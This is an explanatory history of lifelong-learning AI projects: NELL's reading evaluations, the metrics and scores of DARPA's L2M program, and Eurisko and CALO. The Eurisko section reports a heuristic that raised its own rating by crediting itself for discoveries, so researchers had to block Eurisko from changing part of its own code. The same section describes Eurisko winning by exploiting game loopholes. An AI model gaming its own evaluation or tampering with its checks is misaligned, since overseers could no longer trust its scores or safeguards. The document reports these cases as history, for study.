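By 10 July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 rounds, an average of one every two and a half days. It held about 117 million beliefs, but by then the team used the word for every candidate fact, however doubtful. NELL had high confidence in 3.81 million of them, about 3%, meaning that one component gave the fact a probability of at least 0.9 or that several proposed it independently. That is close to the 2010 standard for accepting a fact, so 3.81 million is the fairer number to compare with the original 242,453, and it is nearly sixteen times as large. Most of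 the growth came after October 2012, when the DARPA contract began. Carnegie Mellon University's final report puts the high-confidence beliefs at about 350,000 at that point.

NELL's knowledge base could grow without its reading improving, so Mitchell's team tested reading separately and published the results in 2018. Because NELL's state depended entirely on its knowledge base, the team could recreate an earlier version by retraining the components on the knowledge base from that time. They did this for 12 points between round 166 and round 1,026, which NELL reached in November 2016. Each version read a test collection of web text and ranked its 1,000 most confident answers for each of 18 categories and 13 relations. The team left out any answer on which NELL had ever received human feedback, so that a version could not score well just by repeating a correction. They took 50 answers from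 each list, sampling the top more heavily, and judged about 11,000 answers by hand.

The score, mean average precision, is higher when a reader ranks true answers above false ones. For each true answer in a list, it takes the share of answers up to and including that one that are true. The list's score is the average of those shares. If a list of four answers has one false answer in third place, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score is 0.92. If the false answer comes first, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.64. The score for each version of NELL is the average over all 31 categories and relations.

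The later versions scored higher. Carnegie Mellon University's report gives the rise as 0.30 to 0.55.

This score can rise while the precision of new beliefs falls, because only the score is measured on fixed reading material. Suppose web pages mention some emotions often and others rarely. An early version of a reader gets 90% of its answers right for the common emotions and 30% for the rare ones, and a later version gets 95% and 50%. If both read the same text, half about common emotions and half about rare ones, the score rises from 60% to 72.5%. But the reader collected the common emotions long ago, so all the later version's new beliefs are about rare ones. The precision of new beliefs has fallen from 90% to 50%, even though the reader improved on both kinds of emotion. NELL's own list of emotions followed this course. It started with words like "gladness" and "loneliness", and years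 later it was adding "incredible lightness", "cavilingness" and "nonopprobriousness", along with phrases that do not name emotions at all.

Rereading is thus the fairer test of the promise, and essentially the one Carlson and colleagues proposed in 2010. Four years into the run, Hruschka still described the goal in the same terms in *NELL*. But the earliest version in the test comes from round 166, well after the decline of the first 66 rounds. People also gave NELL unusually many corrections between rounds 100 and 177. The test therefore leaves out the period when NELL ran almost unaided.

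The later knowledge bases also reflected components that the team had added along the way. One, OpenEval, checks a proposed fact by searching the web for evidence. Another represents each name as a list of numbers, so that similar names get similar lists. Some of the rise may therefore come from better engineering rather than NELL's own learning, and the test cannot separate the two. Twelve versions spread over about six years also cannot show whether NELL read better from one day to the next.

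Accuracy also varied widely between categories. For rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, well over 95% of NELL's 1,000 most confident answers were true. For machine learning authors and for capital cities, the figure was well below 50%. Many of the supposed machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields. NELL's constraints could catch such an error only if somebody had supplied a category that contradicted it. Mitchell's team expected NELL to do better if they added neighboring categories, such as authors on human-computer interaction, because a person in one category would usually not belong in the other.

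### How much did people do?

During NELL's first 802 rounds, people gave it 85,088 items of feedback, nearly all of them pointing out false beliefs. The team had initially given it about a dozen examples for each category and relation, or roughly 9,000 for the 754 it had by 2017. People supplied more than nine times as many corrections as starting examples. Project members made most of the corrections for the first two years, and visitors to the project's website and followers on Twitter made most of them later.

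Still, this was light supervision for a program of NELL's size, averaging 2.4 corrections a month for each category or relation. The team also found that corrections became less frequent over the years while the reading score rose, which suggests that NELL did not need more and more help to stay on course.

People also decided what NELL would learn next. For the first six months it only sorted names into categories and pairs of names into relations. Once it was reasonably good at that, the team introduced harder tasks, such as searching the knowledge base for rules on a larger scale and discovering new relations. A component called OntExt looked for new relations. Given the categories "drug" and "disease", for example, it collected sentences that mention a known drug and a known disease, grouped the phrases connecting them, and proposed each group as a possible relation, such as a drug having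 a side effect. A trained classifier filtered the proposals and a person made the final selection. OntExt added 62 relations this way. A newer system proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as relations, far more than NELL's hardware and software could handle, and the team considered asking its Twitter followers which ones would be interesting.

NELL had no way to detect when it had finished a task. It found most of the world's countries within a few hundred rounds but kept looking, at one point for a year without finding a useful new one. There are few planets to find, so its continued search led it to propose "counter earth" and "asteroid ida" as planets. Some parts of the program could not learn. A fixed procedure picked out the noun phrases in a sentence, and if it cut a phrase in the wrong place, no later learning could repair the procedure. Carlson and colleagues had suspected this kind of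 fault in 2010, when NELL listed "Proceedings" as the name of a publication.

Drift also remained a problem. NELL correctly identified many positions in sports teams, such as quarterback and first base, but it also came to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "defence layer" and "cloud layer", as sports positions with high confidence. It had no easy way to detect the mistake.

Mitchell's team nevertheless concluded that NELL was clearly learning to read better over time. The evidence supports that conclusion if we count the help of the people who corrected NELL, filtered its new relations and chose its next lessons. The evidence that NELL could improve by itself is much weaker. During the one long stretch when it ran nearly alone, at the start of 2010, the precision of its new beliefs fell from 90% to 57%.

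### Consistent or correct?

The "layer" error illustrates a difficulty that Mitchell's team thought any learner of this kind would face. NELL could compare its beliefs with one another and with the text it read, but it had no independent access to the facts. It could therefore check whether its beliefs were consistent, but not whether they were correct. All its constraints pushed it towards greater consistency, which the team hoped would make it more accurate. They left open the question of which conditions guarantee that a learner becomes more correct as it becomes more consistent.

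Platanios, Blum and Mitchell found a partial answer, which Mitchell and colleagues explained in their tutorial. Suppose three classifiers use different evidence to judge whether a phrase names a hotel, and their unknown error rates are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the first two agree with probability
$$a_{12} = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1 e_2,$$
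which rearranges to
$$(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2) = 2a_{12} - 1.$$
NELL can measure how often they agree without knowing any correct answers. The three pairs of classifiers give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the first and second agree on 74% of phrases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then
$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$
If all three do better than chance, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%.

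So consistency can reveal accuracy, provided that the errors are independent. The errors of the two components that accepted persistent cookies were not. When classifiers share a mistake, they agree just as they would if both were right, and the calculation makes them look more accurate than they are. A later version of the method allows for some shared errors, treating independent errors as more likely but not certain. On 15 of NELL's categories, its estimates differed from the true accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The team obtained this result in separate experiments, however, and in October 2017 they were still planning to build the method into NELL, along with a component that would direct NELL's effort to where it most needed to improve.

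Even claims that matched the web could be false, since web pages can be wrong. According to Carnegie Mellon University's report, NELL accepted claims that the web mentioned often and did not explicitly judge whether sources were trustworthy. The team wrote a separate program, FactChecker, that used a source's language to judge whether it was stating facts objectively or offering speculation and opinion. They reported better accuracy than earlier methods but still considered the problem open.

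NELL also had trouble with facts that change, such as who is president, because it was not good at attaching dates to its beliefs. For this reason, the judges in the 2010 experiment accepted a team's former coach as a correct answer. Seven years later, the report called dating facts one of NELL's greatest unsolved problems. The problem matters little for a program that reads for a few weeks, but the longer a program runs, the more of its old beliefs go out of date.

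### The end of the run, and what NELL left behind

NELL ran until September 2018, a little over eight and a half years. Mitchell and colleagues gave this date in their June 2019 tutorial but did not explain why the run had ended. It may have ended for lack of money, since the DARPA contract had finished in April 2017, but Mitchell reported that October that DARPA would fund a new project to explore combining NELL, NEIL and other systems into a large store of common-sense knowledge. In February and March 2019, users on Google Groups' *NELL* forum asked why they could no longer reach the project's web server. Other people had been able to download NELL's beliefs, but they could not easily have restarted the program, because nearly all the source code was in a private repository, as one of its maintainers had told the forum in August 2018.

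The knowledge base was used mainly in research, much of it by Mitchell's own group. The DARPA contract paid for a second program, micro-NELL, which analyzed single sentences using what NELL had learned from millions of pages. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", the spots belong to the butterfly, but in "Mary caught the butterfly with the net", Mary is holding the net. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program needs some information about butterflies and nets to tell them apart. One part of micro-NELL used NELL's beliefs and other sources to resolve such cases, and the group reported that it did better than existing methods. Another project gave a neural network access to NELL's beliefs as it processed text, and the network beat the previous best results at finding entities and events on a widely used test.

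The group also let outsiders query NELL, which searched the web on the spot for answers missing from its knowledge base. The research company BBN received a version of this service. Meta-Guide's list of publications includes a 2018 project that converted NELL's beliefs into linked data, a standard format that lets other programs combine them with their own data. These uses partly fulfil the 2010 hope of a knowledge base that would help other AI projects, but they are modest compared with the hope of disruptive progress.

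All of this work assumed that a program needs a great deal of background knowledge to understand text, and that a system like NELL could supply it. Large language models have since acquired broad knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, and they hold it in their weights, without a list of categories or a store of separate facts. NELL stopped about four years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots did not end it, but they removed much of the reason to restart it.

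Mitchell has described the change in similar terms. In a conversation with the computer scientist Rich Sutton on the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalled that AI had for many years assumed that logical notation was the right way to represent knowledge. He said the success of large language models shows how effective natural language is instead, since logical notation covers a smaller range of things. He did not mention NELL here, but NELL stored its beliefs in logical notation. It stored the fact that people serve tea with biscuits as servedWith(tea, biscuits), and it could not store any such fact until its ontology included a suitable relation. Mitchell's page at Carnegie Mellon University describes more recent work that uses models such as GPT-4, with education as a main interest.

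Some researchers still argue for separate stores of knowledge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that curated knowledge can work better than learning from data where people need high accuracy and transparency, as in calculating income tax. NELL's knowledge base would not have met that need, because about 97% of its beliefs had low confidence scores and people had checked only a small fraction of them. But it recorded a source and a confidence score for each belief. Someone who found "cloud layer" among the sports positions could look up where it came from and mark it as wrong, which is much harder to do with a fact stored across millions of a neural network's weights.

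## What did DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program ask for, and how did its systems score?

L2M began in 2018, the year NELL stopped. Mitchell's group had built one system, with no deadline, and devised its own tests. DARPA funded many groups under a four-year program, and an evaluation team worked with them on a common scoring method for systems that drove cars, flew drones and played computer games. L2M's results are therefore easier to compare with its promises, although the scores need careful reading.

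### The request

DARPA's goal for L2M, announced in March 2017, was to build systems that learn while in service and stay within limits they cannot override. The program had two technical areas. Teams in the first were to build systems that apply past lessons to new data, and find ways to monitor a system's behavior, restrict how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary. Teams in the second were to study how living things learn and whether machines could use the same principles.

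The call for proposals followed in May, with a deadline of June 21, as Wright reported in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement* (2017). In DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), Siegelmann, the program manager, asked for "paradigm-changing approaches" and ruled out incremental improvements to existing methods.

Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, used Siegelmann's material to explain the new paradigm. He wrote that current AI follows the model of computing Alan Turing described in 1936, in which a machine runs a program written in advance. A lifelong learner would instead use "Super-Turing" computation, in which the program changes as it runs. None of L2M's metrics tests this idea. Pilly's employer, HRL Laboratories, named its driving system the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture, but trained it with Proximal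 Policy Optimization, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Any network changes its weights during training, even on an ordinary computer, so a high score for learning would not show that a system used Super-Turing computation.

Pilly also described how driverless cars, DARPA's example of a technology that L2M might improve, are retrained. Several weeks pass between a surprising event on the road and the software update that deals with it, and L2M was meant to replace this cycle.

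DARPA's announcements do not give a total budget. An award notice in SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) lists one contract, with the research institute SRI International, at $1,066,830 for the first phase and $1,097,750 for an optional second phase. Multiplying SRI's figure by the 30 groups would not give a sound estimate of the total, because DARPA said its grants and contracts varied in length and size.

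Work on complete systems eventually settled into five teams. Baker and colleagues list their simulators and tasks:

| Team leader | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat (realistic homes) | Classify or find seating, plumbing fixtures and large furniture |
| Teledyne | AirSim (drone flight) | Recognize emergency vehicles from low and high altitude, and traffic equipment from low altitude |
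| HRL Laboratories | CARLA (driving) | Drive a car; ride a motorcycle; ride a motorcycle in the opposite lane |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer (open-world exploration) | Identify targets; navigate despite distractions; forage for particular resources |
| SRI International | StarCraft II (strategy game) | Collect resources; defeat large enemies; defeat small enemies |

### Salamanders, insects and sleep

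The biological projects started from different organisms. DARPA reported that a team at the University of California, Irvine, would study how the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of memory. Researchers at Tufts University studied how animals such as salamanders regenerate, aiming to build robots that could alter their own structure. At Columbia University, Hod Lipson's group trained a neural network to reproduce itself, which is difficult because each step of learning changes the network it must copy.

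In March 2019, DARPA announced an early result from the University of Southern California, where Francisco Valero-Cuevas and his students had built a robotic limb driven by animal-like tendons. The limb taught itself a walking task after five minutes of random movement, and it recovered by itself when something disturbed its balance. Because it learned only one task, the result is little evidence that a system could keep old skills while adding new ones.

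The group later moved on to a simulated four-legged robot, according to workshop slides from the program's second phase in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021). The robot moved at random for a minute and practiced for another minute in each of four conditions: in the air, on the floor, with a light load and with a heavy one. Its median error was less than four degrees. The group had not yet run its planned tests on real hardware.

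Researchers from the universities of Wyoming and Vermont took their idea from neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that changes how active brain cells are and how readily they learn. Their system had two networks. One classified images, and the other used the same image to select which parts of the first network should take part. To prepare the second network, the researchers trained the first on one class after another and adjusted the second so that new learning erased less of the old. On long sequences it had not seen before, the system reached 90% of the performance possible when a learner gets all the material at once. This is an impressive result against a hard baseline, though the system had learned how to avoid forgetting before the test began.

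Argonne's team studied insects because a bee, with about a million neurons, can learn its way to several places miles from the hive. SRI's system learned new tasks in a wake phase. In a sleep phase, it merged them with older skills by training on examples it generated itself. HRL used similar replays and described the result as a car that dreams when parked. In an early test that Pilly reported, a network learned to predict the next frame in six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on the old games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. Thrun had already used a simple form of replay on Xavier in the 1990s, although the biological language was new in some of this work.

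### Five scores for each learner

According to *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022), evaluators, DARPA's advisers and the research teams developed the scoring in regular working group meetings, so the teams helped write the tests they later took.

Each evaluation simulated a system's lifetime. The system could have some training before deployment, and then practiced one task at a time in blocks. Between blocks, it was tested on every task with its learning switched off. In the "condensed" version, each variant of a task appeared once, in a block long enough for the system to master it. In the "dispersed" version, practice on each variant was split into three shorter blocks with other tasks in between. Because a single lifetime might go unusually well or badly, Baker and colleagues recommended averaging results over at least 11 lifetimes.

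The scores draw on simple comparisons. Suppose a system learns to drive a car and gets 80 on the next test. It then practices on a motorcycle, and its car score drops to 72. Backward transfer is the new score divided by the old one:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{72}{80} = 0.9.$$

A value above 1 means the motorcycle practice helped with the car, and a value below 1 means it did harm, so the threshold for lifelong learning is 1.

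Forward transfer uses the same ratio for a task that the system has not yet practiced. If its motorcycle score was 10 before it learned to drive the car and 40 afterwards, forward transfer is 4. The threshold is again 1. The metric measures the head start that one task gives another, but not whether the system then learns faster or reaches a higher level.

Performance maintenance covers a longer period. It subtracts the score after the most recent practice on a task from each later test score on that task, then averages the differences. If the car score is 80 at first, 72 after the motorcycle task and 76 after a third task, the differences are −8 and −4, which average −6. The threshold is zero, but a system that never learned the car task would also score about zero because it would have nothing to forget. Baker and colleagues included runs in which a system showed no learning.

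The other two metrics compare the system with a single-task expert. Relative performance is the total of the system's scores during practice divided by the expert's total. Suppose the expert scores 20, 40, 60 and 80 over four rounds, while the system scores 50, 60, 70 and 80. The totals are 200 and 260, so relative performance is 1.3, although both finish at the same level. A result above 1 may therefore reflect a faster start rather than better final skill.

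Sample efficiency combines the best level that each learner reaches with the amount of practice it needs to get there:

$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{\text{learner's peak}}{\text{expert's peak}} \times \frac{\text{expert's practice}}{\text{learner's practice}}.$$

If the expert peaks at 80 after 1,000 rounds and the learner peaks at 76 after 500, the learner's sample efficiency is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The threshold for both of these metrics is 1. However, a learner that got stuck at 40 after 100 rounds would score 0.5 × 10 = 5, so high sample efficiency is good only if the learner also performs well compared with the expert.

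None of the five metrics measures whether a system stayed within limits it could not override. New and colleagues included a supplementary metric called Learn Burn, which HRL's workshop slides link to safe adaptation, but Baker and colleagues did not report scores for it. HRL built two components for adapting safely to new tasks, but without a published score it is impossible to say how far L2M met this half of its technical goal.

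### What the teams scored

The table below gives average scores for each team's latest system in Baker and colleagues, apart from Penn's object classifiers.

| System | Maintenance (threshold 0) | Forward transfer (1) | Backward transfer (1) | Relative performance (1) | Sample efficiency (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, object search | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne, drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
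| HRL, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| SRI, condensed | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| SRI, alternating | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Penn's search agent improved the most. It searched simulated homes for objects such as chairs and sinks, using images from a camera on its head. The team first tried intrinsic motivation, in which the agent learns to reward itself in addition to receiving the task's reward. They expected this to help knowledge carry over, but the agent scored −60.1 on maintenance. The published test statistics imply that this score is an average over only four lifetimes, but the forgetting was severe enough to be clear from so few.

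The team then switched to a method that builds each task's behavior from shared components, and maintenance rose to −14.0. Further tuning for this metric raised the score to 4.4. That is much better than the first version, but the final score varied so much between lifetimes (a standard deviation of 11.3) that its difference from zero could easily be due to chance.

The results were less encouraging when compared with single-task experts. Relative performance began at 0.75 and ended at 0.88, with little variation between lifetimes. The inventors of the shared-component method had reported better results against experts, and Penn's team suspected that realistic homes and harder tasks explained the difference. For a robot that only needed to find these kinds of objects, a separate specialist for each would have worked better.

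Teledyne's system was the only one of the five teams' main systems to meet all five thresholds in its principal simulator. It used uncertainty to decide when to learn. If an image matched its predictions, the system could safely refine what it had already learned. If the image differed greatly from them, the system protected that earlier learning while it learned from the new image. Two of the five passes were narrow, with backward transfer at 1.00 after rounding and relative performance at 1.03.

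The task also suited the method, because the system had to recognize only a handful of object types and started from the output of networks already trained on large collections of photographs. The team acknowledged that the system needs good input of this kind and can tell tasks apart only if their settings differ enough. When the team removed a component that consolidates memories, maintenance rose from 0.56 to 1.68 and forward transfer fell from 11.69 to 10.47, so the component had helped the system with new tasks but made it somewhat worse at old ones.

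HRL's system had a harder problem. It learned to control two vehicles in traffic, an Audi TT and a Kawasaki motorcycle, which differed in mass, steering and camera direction. It earned rewards for progress and speed within its lane, and any collision ended the attempt. The system combined 11 components and met four of the five thresholds in both kinds of lifetime. It missed the threshold for maintenance, but its score of −0.24 in the condensed version indicates very little forgetting. Its average sample efficiency of 10.02 is uncertain because the standard deviation between lifetimes was 13.88.

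One of HRL's experiments shows that the effect of protecting old knowledge can be hard to predict. The system slowed changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Weakening this protection would normally increase forgetting, but when the team cut it to a tenth of its usual strength in dispersed lifetimes, maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26. Practice blocks in these lifetimes are short, so the system had been protecting skills before it had learned them properly. Relative performance also rose from 1.57 to 2.07, while sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. The improvement in maintenance could still be due to chance (p = 0.055), but the changes in the other two scores probably were not.

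Argonne's team ran the same kind of algorithm on the same tasks in two simulators. In Roundworld, the team's own lightweight environment, the learner passed all five thresholds comfortably. In the more complex L2Explorer, its maintenance score dropped from 15 to −4, and its advantage over single-task experts shrank to 1.2, too little to rule out chance. The comparison shows how much results can depend on using a simple simulator.

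In condensed lifetimes, SRI's final system met or exceeded every threshold except the one for maintenance. When tasks alternated, it also fell below the thresholds for backward transfer and relative performance. Its sample efficiency in that test was high, at 5.89, but its relative performance was only 0.91, so it did not outperform the experts. In a separate comparison, a learner designed for single tasks scored −3.41 on maintenance in condensed lifetimes, close to the final system's −3.05. The errors on these averages are large, but the averages give little reason to think that the final system had solved forgetting.

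Other results from SRI were more promising. Its system had to detect when the game changed without being told. SRI had previously triggered the system's sleep phase on a fixed schedule, then added a statistical detector to trigger it when the task changed, so that the system could consolidate the old skill before practice on the new one overwrote it. Adding the detector to an earlier version of the system improved its maintenance score from −5.68 to −0.53.

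### Half the tests passed

Baker and colleagues tested 18 configurations from all five teams on five metrics, for a total of 90 results. They report in the text that 52 met or exceeded the threshold, but in a table caption they give 45 of 85. A total of 85 would fit 17 configurations, so it may come from an earlier draft. Counting only the averages above their thresholds with a p-value below 0.05 gives 49 of 90. By any of these counts, the systems passed a little over half the tests.

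Forward transfer met its threshold in 13 of the 18 configurations, but performance maintenance did so in only three. Two of those three were versions of Teledyne's classifier, and the third was Argonne's learner in Roundworld. Penn's 4.4 does not count because the researchers required a statistically significant result. The 18 configurations include early versions and systems with parts removed, which might make the program look worse than it was. But of the eight latest results in the table above, all pass on forward transfer and only two pass on maintenance.

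Some of the p-values published for Penn's systems are wrong. For example, the classifier META-KFO scored −20.81 on maintenance, but its p-value is below one in a million, as if the score were far above zero. The error does not seem to have affected the count of three passes, which leaves such cases out.

Baker and colleagues found the gap between forward transfer and maintenance unsurprising, given the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Their data give this explanation limited support. If systems that transferred more also forgot more, the two scores should be negatively correlated, but the correlation was close to zero (0.06). A simpler explanation is that the maintenance threshold is harder to meet. A system passes on forward transfer if practice on one task gives it any reliable head start on another. To pass on maintenance, it has to avoid any average loss, and the significance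 test in effect requires it to improve.

SRI's team also expected high forward transfer even from a learner with no special abilities, because four of its six task variants involved combat and had similar rewards. Forward transfer is a ratio, so it can exaggerate small gains. A rise from 1 to 10 gives a forward transfer of 10, while a rise from 41 to 50 gives only 1.22. Baker and colleagues shifted scores away from zero to keep the ratios from becoming extremely large. They also tried dividing the difference between two scores by their sum, which would give 0.82 and 0.10 for the same two rises. They kept the ratios because readers would find them easier to interpret, but HRL's tenfold transfer does not necessarily mean that driving skill rose tenfold.

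The paper defends the low marks for retention by explaining that its thresholds required perfect memory and no interference between tasks, which it accepts can penalize a system too heavily. That objection is fair for HRL, whose −0.24 counts as a failure just as Penn's original −60.1 does. It is weaker for the other metrics, where a system needs only a small reliable gain to pass. A threshold of zero was also reasonable because DARPA had asked for systems that learn "without forgetting previous learning".

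### What a lifetime left out

The simulated lifetimes drew on very few tasks, whereas a deployed machine might work for years and meet situations that nobody had planned for. New and colleagues expected a simulated lifetime to contain tens of thousands to millions of learning experiences, but HRL's system had only three tasks with two variants each, about as many things to learn as there were objects in Thrun and Mitchell's 1994 photographs. The evaluators also fixed the order of the tasks in advance. New and colleagues thought a lifelong learner should in principle be able to choose its own tasks and handle several at once, but they left both abilities for later work.

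The systems did learn during what the program called deployment, whereas the usual practice is to finish all training beforehand. But this deployment took place in a simulator, where the systems received a score after every attempt. A real car receives no such score for its driving, and its mistakes during practice can injure people. The results don't directly show whether a car would become safer with experience.

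Baker and colleagues left computing time out of the main evaluation, partly because a slow method might later become faster. An appendix gives an estimate from early versions of the systems, using a measure they call crude. Processing one learning experience took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long in a lifetime of several tasks as it did for a single-task expert. This suggests that the extra computing time was moderate over a few tasks, but it doesn't show whether that would hold over hundreds.

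A sixth metric, performance recovery, might have come closer to testing the promise of a machine that adapts better with experience. It was supposed to measure how quickly a system returned to its old level of performance after a change had made it worse. The evaluators counted the learning experiences the system needed for each recovery and fitted a line to the counts. If a system took 1,000 experiences to recover the first time, 800 the second and 600 the third, the downward slope would show that it was learning to adapt.

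Some systems never got back to their old level, so they had no recovery time to count. Scores also fluctuated so much that it was hard to tell when a system had recovered, and fitting a slope to uncertain counts made the uncertainty worse. Baker and colleagues had sound reasons to drop the metric, and they hoped to return to it later. Without it, though, the published averages don't show that some systems never recovered, which was one of the more serious failures they encountered.

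### Drones, recycling and a chip

By October 2021 L2M had a new manager, Ted Senator, and its second phase focused on practical systems. DARPA invited the teams to a workshop on how others might use their results. Teledyne was furthest along, testing an object-recognition system in a commercial setting and on the SkyRaider, a drone made by its subsidiary Teledyne FLIR.

Teledyne also proposed using its method to sort recyclable waste. It compared the method with DenseNet, a standard image classifier that had reached about 92% accuracy on ten kinds of object. With 27 kinds to learn, DenseNet was 64.0% accurate and Teledyne's method was 88.1% accurate. These are Teledyne's own figures for one collection of objects.

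A group at the University of Texas at San Antonio designed a lifelong learning chip called GENESIS, which it described as the first of its kind. The group claimed the chip used 161 times less power than leading alternatives and ran twice as fast. The design had reached tape-out, the stage at which engineers send it to be manufactured. SRI was looking for partners to use its system in military command and surveillance, and HRL was considering how a car might earn its owner's trust by learning from feedback every day.

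These were tests and proposals, and DARPA has not said publicly which of them led to a product. The agency's summary, *L2M*, repeats the original goals and marks the program as complete but does not name any system in regular use. Some of the teams' work may have continued inside companies or in military projects that do not publish their results.

The program left tools for other researchers. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory released software that records the necessary data and calculates the five metrics, and members of the evaluation team published the L2Explorer simulator. Baker and colleagues designed the metrics to work with any kind of learner. They also advised future evaluators to check that a system has learned a task before measuring how well it remembers the task.

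## Did other attempts at continual learning do better?

NELL, L2M and the robot experiments are the best-known attempts to build machines that keep learning, but they may not be typical. In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues looked for systems comparable to NELL and found few if any that worked. Researchers had applied several general architectures for problem solving and learning, including Soar, PRODIGY and Mitchell's own THEO, to problems from many fields, but nobody had let one learn continuously for a sustained period. Two earlier projects with similar goals, Eurisko and CALO, left enough evidence to examine closely. Companies did better with much narrower learning systems that updated all the time.

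### Eurisko and the discovery of rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that could make discoveries. His first, AM, explored elementary mathematics by altering its concepts and keeping the results that looked interesting. Each concept was a short piece of code in the language Lisp, so AM could turn "a set of sets" into "a list of lists" by replacing one word. Such changes often produced something meaningful while the definitions were two lines long. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and useful results became rarer. AM also could not find powerful new heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose which changes to try. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, called this its ultimate limitation.

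Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to remove the limitation. It would treat heuristics as another kind of concept that it could study, alter and combine. In 1983, *EURISKO* set two goals for any program of this type. The same methods should lead to discoveries in several fields, and at least a few discoveries should be useful and new to mankind. Lenat's first attempts went badly because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, and altering a block nearly always broke it. Over six years he divided the heuristics into dozens of small parts. The average part shrank from 60 lines to three, and altered heuristics began to make sense.

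Eurisko's most famous result came from a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of ships, following more than 100 pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and Eurisko learned from simulated battles:

1. It designed two fleets and simulated a battle between them, which took from 2 to 30 minutes.
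2. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed several general rules, any of which would explain the result.
3. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
4. It used the surviving rules to narrow down the next round of designs.

Lenat's starting design was a fleet of 20 large ships, much like the ones most human players brought. Eurisko ended up with 96 slow, heavily armored ships carrying many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost about 15 ships and the enemy lost five, but the enemy had far fewer to begin with. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the project had ever played the game. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the features Eurisko had exploited, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.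 Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general rules about the game still held. One general rule, which favored nearly extreme solutions, quickly led Eurisko to a ship with almost no defense that played a key part in the second win. This is a case of forward transfer, though only from one version of a game to the next.

The journalist George Johnson, in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, wrote that the program followed principles it had discovered itself, with some help from its inventor. That help was considerable, since Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found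 loopholes rather than principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

Results in other fields were mixed. In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over 500 hours. Both the program and Lenat rated 200 of these as interesting, and 11 of them were valuable new heuristics. But none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the two areas it had explored. Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. Elementary mathematics was already well explored, and Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in fields that people have hardly explored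 and where a program can run its own experiments.

Eurisko could also change how it judged itself. One new heuristic soon had nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat's group could not at first see why. They discovered that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could interfere with any safeguard in the ordinary code in the same way, so the group stopped Eurisko from changing a small part of the program. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also improve its own control code, but its attempts always caused bugs.

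According to Mitchell and colleagues, Eurisko never ran for a sustained period because Lenat decided that it would quickly reach a plateau. Eurisko did use 1,300 hours of computing on fleet design, or 54 days, not much less than the 67 days of NELL's first run. But Lenat accumulated those hours mostly overnight, sometimes on several machines at once, and edited the rules between runs. One episode supports Lenat's judgment. Eurisko had made the Traveller game a separate topic with its own list of tasks, but it gradually ran out of things to try, and within days it merged the topic back into games in general.

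For each new field, someone had to enter another large set of concepts and starting heuristics by hand. According to the website LessWrong, this is why Lenat moved on to Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense concepts and facts. He had intended Cyc to supply Eurisko with general knowledge. Eurisko met his two goals in a few fields, with a great deal of help, but it could never be left to learn on its own.

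### CALO, the office assistant

In 2003 DARPA began a program called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). The agency wanted software that could adapt to changing situations without constant reprogramming, a goal much like that of L2M 14 years later. SRI International's *Artificial intelligence* describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI led the largest effort within PAL, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). CALO was supposed to reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and cope with surprises. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) describes CALO's purpose as helping computers understand what their users intend.

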